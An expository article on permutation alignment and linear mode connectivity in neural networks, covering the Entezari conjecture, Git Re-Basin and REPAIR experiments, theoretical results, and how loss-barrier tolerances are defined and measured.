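# When trained neural networks count as nearly the same: permutation alignment, linear mode connectivity and the stability of interpretations

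## Reordered units, straight lines between networks, and the question of sameness

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. Training the same design twice on the same data, with a different random start each time, produces two quite different sets of weights, even though the two networks usually perform about equally well. Some of that difference is only in how the units inside each network are ordered. The order is arbitrary, so one training run can put in position 17 a unit that another run would put in position 402. Permutation alignment reorders one network's units so that they correspond to the other's. Researchers commonly check the result by averaging the two networks' weights and measuring how well the averaged network does the task. If every weighted average of the two networks performs about as well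 as the originals, the two are linearly mode connected.

This matters for merging models and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers normally study one network, but they want their findings to hold for a network from another training run. The findings carry over if the two networks differ only in the order of their units, but that is much less clear if the networks are only nearly the same after reordering.

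### Layers, weights and random seeds

The multilayer perceptron, the simplest common neural network design, computes in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce its activation. A popular choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer turns the previous layer's activations z into σ(Wz + b), where W is a table of weights with one row per unit, b lists the biases and σ is the nonlinear function. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width.

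The loss is a single number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples, such as the average squared difference between its outputs and the right answers. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly many thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A random seed determines both, so training with a new seed gives a different network.

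### Swapping two units

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The first unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and the second has (−1, 1). The output is 3 times the first activation plus 1 times the second. On the input (5, 2), the first unit computes 5 − 2 = 3, and the second computes −5 + 2 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9.

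Swapping the two units gives the first unit incoming weights (−1, 1) and the second (1, −1), so the same input now produces activations of 0 and 3 instead of 3 and 0. If the outgoing weights stayed where they were, the output would be 3 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 instead of 9. But if they move with their units, the output is 1 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9, as before. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because a hidden layer contributes a sum with one term per unit, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026).

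This is permutation symmetry, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. The general rule uses a permutation matrix P, a square table of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column. Multiplying by P on the left reorders the rows of whatever follows. As Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write it, the reordered network has

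W′ = PW and b′ = Pb in the chosen layer, and W′ = WPᵀ in the next one,

where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and undoes the reordering. The rule works because σ acts on each unit separately. Reordering before σ is then the same as reordering after it, and the Pᵀ in the next layer cancels the P.

A layer of d units has d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and a network's total is the product of its layers' counts. For a perceptron with three layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues report 10^3498 possible reorderings.

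All of these reorderings give the same output on every input. Zhao and colleagues treat this as the strictest kind of symmetry, distinct from looser kinds that preserve only the loss, or preserve the outputs only on some of the data. ReLU networks also have an exact symmetry called positive rescaling, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, doubling the incoming weights of the first unit above to (2, −2) and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 keeps the output on (5, 2) at 6 × 1.5 = 9. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that every map of the whole weight space that preserves a ReLU network's function and meets a technical smoothness condition is a combination of reordering and positive rescaling. Particular weight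 settings can still give the same function for other reasons. For instance, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.

### The straight line between two networks

Write θ_A and θ_B for the complete lists of weights and biases of two networks of the same design. Linear interpolation blends them entry by entry:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1.

At λ = 0 this is network A, at λ = 1 it is network B, and at λ = 0.5 it is their average. One can run the network at any point in between and measure its loss. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. (Some papers instead subtract an average of the end losses weighted by position on the line; the results agree when the ends have equal loss.) Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is approximately zero. The loss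 tends to peak near the middle (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026, *BUMP*), so many experimenters test only the midpoint.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the test to find out how much the randomness in training matters. They made two copies of a network with random starting weights and trained them on the same images, but in different orders and with different random alterations. Then they measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. For every image classifier except the smallest, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, although both trained copies worked well. The barrier disappeared only when the copies shared the early part of training, which was about the first 3% for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and 20% for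 the larger ResNet-50. Networks from different seeds don't share starting weights or any of the training.

A high barrier doesn't necessarily mean that the two networks learned different things, as the two-unit example shows. Let A be the original network and B its swapped copy. Suppose A is perfect, so the right answers on the inputs (5, 2) and (2, 5) are 9 and 3, and let the loss be the mean squared error on those two inputs.

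| λ | Output on (5, 2) | Output on (2, 5) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 (average) | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 14.06 |
| 1 (swapped copy) | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The barrier is 45, even though the two networks compute exactly the same function. At the midpoint, the incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. Swapping B's units back before averaging reduces the barrier to 0.

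The cancellation here is complete because the two units are exact opposites. In a larger network the damage is usually partial, but it has the same cause. Weights are averaged position by position, and after a reordering the same position holds unrelated units in the two networks. Two unrelated weight vectors with many entries are close to perpendicular, so if they have equal length, their average is only about 0.71 times as long as either and points halfway between them. The averaged unit then responds weakly to what each original unit responded to. The next layer receives these weakened activations, and its own weights have been averaged in the same way.

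Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, ran this comparison on real networks by making copies of a trained network with randomly reordered units and measuring the barriers between them. In networks with one hidden layer, the barrier first grew with width and then shrank, becoming small in very wide layers, so averaging with a reordered copy doesn't always fail. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. In VGG and ResNet, two standard families of deep image classifiers, it was high throughout.

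They then measured the barriers between networks trained from different seeds and found nearly the same pattern as for the reordered copies across widths, depths and datasets. They use this resemblance as part of their case for a bolder conjecture, that most networks trained with SGD would have no barrier between them once their units were suitably reordered. The resemblance alone is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two networks that had learned thoroughly different things would also have a high barrier between them. The reordered copies do show that a barrier between unaligned networks can't be used to distinguish a difference in unit order from a difference in what the networks learned, which is why the interesting measurements are all made after alignment.

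### Features and circuits

Researchers who interpret neural networks rarely describe a network by listing its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods they use instead, two of which recur below.

The first is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations. It is used because single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In the form given in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the n activations x into a much longer list of m numbers, f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most of the m numbers at zero for any given input. Each column of the decoder's weight matrix is a direction in the space of activations,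 so the autoencoder expresses x as a sum of a few directions chosen from many. Each learned component, with its encoder row and decoder column, is called a latent. An interpreter labels a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is active, and whatever the label describes is usually called a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that directions found this way were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights.

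A circuit is a claim about which parts of a network do a particular job. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) treats the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph. Researchers often look for circuits with activation patching. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, they run the model on a clean input, replace one component's activation with its value on a contrasting input, and measure how much the output changes. Components whose replacement changes it a lot are candidates for the circuit. The standard check, called faithfulness, is to disable everything outside the circuit, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see whether the behaviour remains.

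An exact reordering of units preserves both kinds of description. If someone reorders a layer's units, its activations x become Px. Replacing the encoder's weights W_enc with W_enc Pᵀ and reordering the decoder's rows to match leaves the output of f unchanged, because PᵀP is the identity. Every latent is therefore active on the same inputs and at the same strength. A circuit also keeps its nodes and edges, and only the position numbers change. A statement such as "unit 17 detects curves" may no longer be true, because a different unit may now be in position 17.

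### Two questions about nearly equal networks

Two networks trained from different seeds are almost never exact reorderings of each other. Even after the best available alignment, their weights differ, and so do their outputs on at least some inputs. Unlike exact equivalence, calling them the same therefore requires a tolerance, the largest difference at which two networks still count as the same. For instance, Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable when the error rose by less than 2% along the line, a margin they chose to allow for noise and to match earlier results on curved paths between networks.

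A tolerance adds networks to the class that counts as the same, and some of these additions look harmless. If the outgoing weight 3 in the small example is changed to 3.01, the output on (5, 2) becomes 9.03. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, yet few people would object to treating them as equal. But a tolerance on the loss limits only an average over some set of examples. It doesn't directly limit how a network computes its outputs, or what it does with inputs outside that set. Whether the class contains only near-copies or also networks that work differently inside depends on the tolerance, the measure and the inputs.

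The other question is whether descriptions that exact reordering leaves unchanged also survive the difference that remains after alignment. The cancellation of P and Pᵀ doesn't apply here, because that difference isn't a reordering. It can also be large, since a barrier near zero limits how far the loss rises along the line between the aligned networks, but not how far apart their weights are. It can affect a sparse autoencoder or a circuit search run on the second network.

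## The conjecture that trained networks share one basin

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights. A basin is a low region in which the straight line between any two points also stays low. Every good solution has an enormous number of reordered copies at the same height, scattered across the landscape. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these copies account for nearly all of the separate basins that training finds, so the right reorderings would move most trained networks into the same basin.

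### What the conjecture covers

In the formal version there is a width h such that, for every network at least that wide, a set S of weight settings exists with two properties. SGD ends in S with high probability, and every θ in S has a permutation Q(θ) such that the barrier between any two members, once reordered, is approximately zero. (The formula in the paper reorders only one network of each pair, but the informal statement reorders both.)

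The conjecture covers only solutions found by SGD. This excludes many minima that ordinary training almost never reaches, which researchers know about only through artificial optimisation methods and training set-ups. The conjecture also excludes networks narrower than h, without giving a value for h, and allows a small share of SGD runs to fall outside S. Entezari and colleagues considered positive rescaling too, but set it aside because SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights and so favours particular scalings, whereas it is equally likely to produce any ordering of the units.

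Most later experiments test only a pairwise version of the conjecture, in which some reordering of network B removes its barrier with network A. This version is easier to satisfy because B can be reordered differently for each network it is paired with. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) concluded that the existing evidence supported only the pairwise version.

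### Indirect evidence from permuted copies

The obvious test is to try every reordering of the hidden units. Entezari and colleagues could do this only for networks with a single hidden layer of up to 16 units, and 16 units already have about 2 × 10^13 orderings. For larger networks, they relied on the comparison described earlier, between networks from different seeds and randomly reordered copies of one network. The copies satisfy the conjecture by construction, so if the networks from different seeds behave like the copies in every measurable way, the conjecture gains some support.

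They also compared the two groups after using simulated annealing to search for better orderings. This method proposed random reorderings and kept those that lowered the error of the averaged network. It barely lowered the barriers when aligning five networks at once. It did much better with only two, lowering the barriers to zero for some perceptrons trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The search succeeded and failed in much the same cases when run on the permuted copies. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two groups were similar.

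Ainsworth and colleagues objected in 2022 that this pattern would also appear if there were many different basins, each with its own set of reordered copies. Ruling this out requires removing the barrier between two independently trained networks.

### The Git Re-Basin experiments

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to do this by pairing units in three ways: comparing their weights, comparing their activations, or searching directly for a pairing that gives a low loss. The results depended on the dataset and the network's width.

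All three methods brought the barrier to zero for perceptrons with three hidden layers of 512 units trained on MNIST. The average of two aligned networks sometimes had a lower loss on new images than either original.

They trained VGG-16 and ResNet20 classifiers at several widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and aligned them by their weights. A clear barrier remained at standard width, but it shrank as the layers got wider and reached zero for very wide ResNet20s, up to 32 times the standard width. This was the first reported zero barrier between independently trained ResNets. They couldn't train a VGG-16 at eight times the standard width because it didn't fit in their hardware's memory.

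ImageNet is much harder, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two ResNet50s of standard width trained on it, which reduced the barrier by 67% compared with averaging them unaligned. After alignment, the averaged network classified 51% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for a normal ResNet50. They suggested that wider networks would close the gap but didn't test this on ImageNet.

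They also list cases in which their methods failed, including VGG networks trained on MNIST, MNIST perceptrons trained with an unsuitable learning rate (the size of each training step), and ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose design allows few reorderings. The learning-rate failures are a problem for a simple reading of the conjecture, because the dataset is easy and networks of the same design otherwise connect without trouble. The training procedure seems to matter as well as the width.

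The barrier after alignment also depends on the stage of training. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned pairs of perceptrons at successive points in training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found no low-barrier reordering early on, and the barrier after alignment fell only gradually. This suggests that training produces connectivity, rather than connectivity being a property of the whole weight space. However, they also cite concurrent work by Benzing and colleagues (2022), who found that a reordering computed at the end of training also connected the untrained networks. So a suitable reordering can exist at the start even when a search at that stage doesn't find it.

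Ainsworth and colleagues also aligned two networks trained on different data. They divided CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, so that one ResNet20 was trained on 80% of the examples from half the classes and 20% from the rest, and the other on the reverse. After alignment, a blend of the two had a lower loss on the full range of test images than either network, though it was worse than a network trained on all the data. A successful merge therefore doesn't require the two networks to have learned the same things.

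### Shrinking activations and the REPAIR correction

The zero barrier for ResNets conflicted with an earlier result. Singh and Jaggi (2020) had matched units more flexibly, letting one unit correspond to a weighted mixture of several, and had still found a 16-point drop in accuracy between two ResNet18s on CIFAR-10. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced the disagreement to the effect of averaging on the activations.

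Take a pair of aligned units in the first layer. The averaged unit's input to the nonlinear function is the average of the two original inputs, X₁ and X₂. If both vary equally from image to image and have correlation ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ((1 + ρ)/2) · Var(X₁).

Identical units have ρ = 1, so averaging them loses no variance. Jordan and colleagues report that ρ is typically about 0.4 for aligned units, which leaves 70% of the variance. The formula doesn't strictly apply to deeper layers, but the loss builds up there. In averaged VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance in the last layers had fallen more than tenfold. In a 35-layer perceptron, it was almost zero, so the final layers responded nearly identically to every image.

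Their correction, REPAIR, restores the lost variation. For each chosen unit, they measure the mean and standard deviation of its values on training images in both original networks. They then rescale and shift the unit in the averaged network so that its mean is the average of the two original means, and its standard deviation is the average of the two original standard deviations. About 5,000 images are enough to set the scales. They then fold the scales into the weights, so the corrected network has the original architecture.

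REPAIR raised the midpoint accuracy of two aligned ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the original networks. On ImageNet, it raised the midpoint accuracy of two ResNet50s from below 1% to 56.5%, which still left a barrier of about 20 percentage points. Doubling the width of the ResNet50s reduced the barrier to 12.9 points, consistent with the guess that harder datasets need wider networks. REPAIR also removed most of the effect of depth. The barrier between aligned VGG networks grew as depth increased from 11 to 19 layers, but with REPAIR it stayed small and roughly flat.

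The conflict with Singh and Jaggi arose from the choice of normalization layer. Most ResNets use BatchNorm, which rescales activations using averages recorded during training. Blending the weights makes those averages out of date, so they can't compensate for the shrinkage. Ainsworth and colleagues used LayerNorm in their CIFAR networks, which recalculates the scale for every input. For ResNet20s at eight times the standard width, Jordan and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy at the uncorrected midpoint with LayerNorm and 32.3% with BatchNorm. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%.

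How much this supports the conjecture is debatable. Jordan and colleagues showed that REPAIR, a simple adjustment, can turn a network on the straight line between the originals into a good one, but they acknowledge that the corrected network no longer lies on that line. They needed the correction to get low barriers from standard designs at practical widths. Unlike positive rescaling, the correction changes the function the averaged network computes, because nothing in the next layer compensates for it.

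The correlation of 0.4 means that, in a linear fit, a unit's value accounts for only about 16% of the variance in its partner's value. Networks that merge well after correction can therefore be quite far from reordered copies of each other.

### Measurements since then

Further tests have mostly confirmed that width matters, without settling whether standard networks share a basin. In *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024) measured the training-loss barriers that remained after weight matching in several common designs. The barriers were 0.38 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 1.28 for VGG19 and 4.63 for DenseNet, another image classifier. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the barrier was 5.95. Adding the original networks' loss of 0.71 gives 6.66, close to the loss of 6.91 from assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes.

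They therefore proposed a weaker claim, the star domain conjecture. It allows that two ordinary solutions may have a barrier between them, but holds that some special solution connects to all the others after their neurons are reordered. To find such a solution, they trained candidates by lowering the loss along the straight lines to as many as 50 other networks, then tested them on networks left out of that training. The barrier for ResNet-18 fell from 0.38 to 0.08 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell from 5.95 to 2.79, which is still far too high for the networks to count as connected.

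Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis that includes results from earlier work, gives barriers in test loss for pairs of networks before and after weight matching:

| Network | Dataset | Unaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, 2× width | CIFAR-10 | 5.45 | 0.86 |
| ResNet20, 4× width | CIFAR-10 | 3.26 | 0.80 |
| ResNet20, 8× width | CIFAR-10 | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| ResNet20, 16× width | CIFAR-10 | 2.12 | 0.07 |
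| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.31 | 0.24 |
| ResNet20, 8× width | CIFAR-100 | 8.37 | 1.54 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 7.36 | 0.64 |
| ResNet20, 2× width, with BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 4.99 | 4.62 |

At eight times the standard width, the aligned barrier is more than ten times higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The width needed for alignment to remove the barrier therefore depends on the task as well as the network's design. In the BatchNorm row, alignment barely lowers the barrier, as Jordan and colleagues' account of shrinking activations would predict.

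Other researchers have extended alignment to new designs. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adapts weight matching to networks that send each input through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Others have worked on transformers, which underlie language models and have additional symmetries.

The conjecture's status has changed little. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (November 2026) still presents it as a conjecture with empirical support. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight-line connections typically need either a shared early stretch of training or a reordering of units. However, some networks whose design fixes the roles of individual units connect without any alignment, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues discuss in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026).

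### What theorists have proved

Existing proofs explain why width helps, but they apply to networks unlike those in the experiments. Entezari and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. With high probability, some reordering of the hidden units makes the blended network's output close to the corresponding blend of the two networks' outputs. The bound on the error shrinks with width h as h^(−1/(2d+4)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound requires multiplying the width by about 2^1572.

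In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024) extended the result to trained networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its weights. In a very wide network trained with very small steps, the units behave almost like independent draws from a probability distribution that is the same for every seed. Two large samples from the same distribution can be paired so that the two units in most pairs are close together. Averaging two close units changes each only slightly, so the averaged network still works.

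Ferbach and colleagues' theorem holds for any chosen error and any chosen chance of failure. If the layer is wide enough and the training steps are small enough, then, except with that chance of failure, some reordering of neurons keeps the blended network's output within that error of the same blend of the two original networks' outputs. This applies to almost every input and every point on the line. It is a stronger result than a low barrier, which limits only an average loss. The two networks must draw their starting weights from the same distribution and train for the same length of time, and the data must be bounded. The nonlinear function must also be bounded, which rules out ReLU in the theorem as stated, although Ferbach and colleagues say that a weaker condition would be enough.

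For deeper networks, Ferbach and colleagues' proof needs the weights of different units in a layer to be independent. This is true before training, but nobody has established it for deep networks after training. For random Gaussian weights and an error ε, the required width of each layer also grows roughly as (1/ε) raised to the required width of the layer before. Ignoring constants, five inputs and an error of 0.1 would require about 10^5 units in the first hidden layer and 10^100,000 in the second. Ferbach and colleagues call this growth excessive compared with the networks people use. They get more realistic widths if the weight vectors vary in only a few directions, and in perceptrons trained on MNIST they found that the effective number of directions was correlated with connectivity.

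Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As these networks get wider, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. For networks with no nonlinear function, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering connects all the zero-loss solutions of a certain family, though the connecting paths may be curved.

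### Two networks that no reordering connects

Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks to show why the conjecture must be limited to networks trained with SGD. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The correct label is "positive" when x₁ is below zero and x₂ is above zero, and "negative" otherwise. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, and classifies a point as "positive" when its output is at least zero.

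Working through the weights, both networks compute the same output on the square:

f(x₁, x₂) = −max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₂).

They do it in a different order. In network A, the first layer computes max(0, −x₂) and passes x₁ along as 1 − x₁, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second layer then computes max(0, x₁). Network B processes x₁ in its first layer, passes x₂ along as x₂ + 1, and processes x₂ in its second layer.

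The units in each hidden layer can be ordered in two ways, so B has four reorderings. Averaging A with any of them gives a network that is wrong on a quarter of the square. With two of the reorderings, the averaged network outputs −1 everywhere, so it classifies no point as positive. With the other two, it classifies a point as positive whenever x₁ is no greater than x₂. Reordering can't fix this because it moves units only within a layer, and A and B carry out the same step in different layers.

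This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand. They argue that the same construction would work inside larger networks, for instance with a pair of ResNets in which different layers do nothing. They also argue that SGD must be biased away from such pairs, though nobody has identified the mechanism.

A barrier that remains after the best possible reordering doesn't prove that two networks behave differently on their data. In this example, A and B agree exactly on every input in the square and differ only outside it, yet even the best reordering leaves a barrier between them.

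### Why a failed search doesn't refute the conjecture

Refuting the conjecture for a particular pair of networks requires showing that none of their reorderings gives a low barrier. Even a modest perceptron has far too many reorderings to check, and a failed search may have missed a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for realistically wide networks. Crisostomi likewise sees no practical way to prove or disprove it, and advises researchers not to rely on suitable reorderings existing. The conjecture also leaves the width h unspecified, so a defender can attribute any failure to the networks being too narrow.

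Searches sometimes miss good reorderings. Entezari and colleagues' simulated annealing couldn't reduce the barrier between permuted copies of VGG and ResNet networks, even though undoing the permutation would have brought it to zero. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching normally goes through the layers repeatedly until the match stops improving. When they limited it to one pass on their ImageNet networks, the averaged network's accuracy was about 7% instead of 51%.

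Still, search failure may not explain every remaining barrier. In a handful of tests on permuted copies, weight matching recovered the exact permutation within three or four passes. Crisostomi compared it with a different algorithm and got nearly the same barriers on CIFAR-10 with LayerNorm networks, including 0.86 and 0.85 for ResNet20s at twice the standard width. These checks make a gross search failure less likely, but both algorithms look for the reordering that makes the weights most similar, so both could miss one that gives a lower barrier with less similar weights.

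Narrower claims are easier to test. An example is the claim that weight matching brings the barrier between two CIFAR-10 ResNet20s at 16 times the standard width below 0.1 in test loss. An experiment can show this to be false because it specifies a method, an architecture, a dataset and a tolerance. Crisostomi's average barrier of 0.07 is within that tolerance but would exceed one of 0.05.

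## What a tolerance measures and how much it admits

A tolerance can decide whether two networks count as the same, but it means little until three other choices are fixed: what to measure (loss, accuracy or the outputs themselves), which inputs to measure it on, and what correction, if any, to apply to the networks first. Published papers make these choices differently, and the same pair of networks can pass under one set of choices and fail under another.

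### Two formulas for the loss barrier

The two common versions of the loss barrier differ in what they subtract. Write L_A and L_B for the losses of the two networks and L(λ) for the loss at position λ on the line between them. Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the end losses, and Entezari and colleagues subtract the value on a straight ramp from L_A to L_B:

mean version: max L(λ) − (L_A + L_B)/2

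ramp version: max [L(λ) − (1 − λ)L_A − λL_B]

Suppose L_A is 0.10, L_B is 0.30, and the loss rises between them in a straight line. The highest loss is 0.30 and the mean of L_A and L_B is 0.20, so the mean version gives a barrier of 0.10. The ramp version gives 0 because the loss stays on the straight line between L_A and L_B. Entezari and colleagues chose the ramp version so that a loss that changes linearly from one network to the other would have no barrier.

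The ramp version is sometimes stricter. If the loss jumps to 0.30 right beside network A and stays there, the mean version still gives 0.10, but the ramp version gives almost 0.20. The two versions differ by at most half the gap between L_A and L_B. Ainsworth and colleagues state the mean version only for networks with roughly equal losses. Both versions are still in use. Kiss and colleagues used the mean version in November 2026. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) use the ramp version.

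A ramp barrier of zero doesn't show that the two networks are equally good. In the first example, B has three times the loss of A. Calling them nearly equivalent requires a separate limit on the difference between L_A and L_B.

Both formulas also ignore dips in loss. Kiss and colleagues aligned pairs of ResNet-20s at 16 times the standard width and found that moving a tenth of the way from one network to the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Performance can therefore vary slightly along a line with no barrier. Papers that report only the midpoint can give a negative barrier when the averaged network has a lower loss than the originals. Ito and colleagues report −0.183 for perceptrons trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Neither formula can give a negative number when applied to the whole line, because the line includes its endpoints.

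In practice, researchers measure only some points on the line. Entezari and colleagues used the midpoint after finding that the value there differed from the maximum by less than 0.0001 in their experiments. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) measures the loss at 21 points and acknowledges that this could miss a rise narrower than the spacing between them.

Barriers are also hard to compare across tasks. A rise of 5 percentage points in error matters far more for a digit classifier that normally gets 2% wrong than for an ImageNet classifier that gets 24% wrong. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) criticises the usual barrier for not reflecting this. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) defines a relative barrier alongside the absolute one. A tolerance set for one of these barriers can't be applied to the other.

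### Loss, accuracy and corrections

Whether a line between two networks stays within tolerance can depend on whether we measure loss or accuracy. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability.

If a two-class classifier made by averaging networks gives the right class a probability of 0.49 where the originals gave 0.51, it gets that image wrong, but the loss on the image rises by only 0.04. If this happened on many images, accuracy would fall sharply while the loss barely moved. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, similarly found that when two copies of a network were trained on different parts of a dataset, accuracy on the line between them sometimes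 dropped by up to 15% although the loss barrier was between 0.1 and 1, which they call small. A barrier near 1 is fairly large, though, since a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.30.

A loss barrier can also occur without an accuracy barrier. A classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Suppose two networks each give the right class a logit of 2 and the wrong class a logit of 0. The probability of the right class is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If averaging their weights shrinks the logits to 0.2 and 0, the probability falls to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. This is a loss barrier of 0.47, but accuracy doesn't change because the predicted class is the same.

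Temperature scaling corrects this kind of shrinkage. It divides all of a network's logits by one positive number, the temperature, normally chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. Here, a temperature of 0.1 turns 0.2 back into 2 and removes the loss barrier. As Kiss and colleagues point out, this scaling never changes the predicted labels, so it can't repair a drop in accuracy.

The REPAIR correction goes further because it can change the network's predictions. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points in accuracy, the aligned CIFAR-10 ResNet18s described earlier fail without the correction and pass with it. Both results are correct, but only the result without the correction applies to the straight line between the networks.

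One could also compare the weights directly. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports the distance between two networks' weights, their loss barrier before and after alignment, and a measure of how similar their activations are. But weight distance is hard to interpret. Frankle and colleagues found that it remained far from zero for networks with no barrier between them, and that it did not change distinctly at the stage of training where the barrier disappeared.

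### The choice of inputs

Entezari and colleagues report barriers in training loss, while Frankle and colleagues mostly report barriers in test error. The latter found that for small image classifiers, it made almost no difference whether they measured the barrier on training or test images. But for Inception-v3, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, two copies that shared the first 16% of training had no barrier on test images, while on training images a barrier remained at every splitting point the researchers tried.

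Hepburn and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, in which overfitting can produce a plateau in the test loss that is mistaken for linear connectivity. Overfitted networks do much better on their training examples than on new ones, so a flat test loss may mean only that every network along the path does about equally badly on new examples.

A tolerance measured only on training images can count networks as the same even when they disagree on most new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained 20 networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10 with random labels in place of the correct ones, so the networks had to memorise the labels. By the end of training, they agreed almost perfectly on the training images, and such a tolerance would count all 20 as the same. On new images, they disagreed more and more as training went on, while becoming more confident. Across seeds, the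 label predicted for a new image was uniformly distributed over the ten classes, which implies that two such networks agree on only about one new image in ten.

With the correct labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets of images, so ordinary training doesn't produce anything this extreme.

### How small counts as zero

Many papers say that two networks are connected when the barrier is "approximately zero" and don't give a number. Ito and colleagues do this, and the average midpoint barriers they report after alignment range from −0.183 to 0.167.

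Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, describe a stricter convention, which sets the threshold at the sampling noise of the measurement. A test set is a random sample of possible inputs, so a measured error rate is slightly off from the true one. For a network that gets 10% of 10,000 test images wrong, the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

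A barrier smaller than this is hard to tell apart from no barrier. But the threshold depends on the test set as well as the networks. With a million test images, the standard error would be 0.03 points. A real barrier of 0.1 points would be within the noise on the small test set but well outside it on the large one, so collecting more test data would stop the networks from counting as the same.

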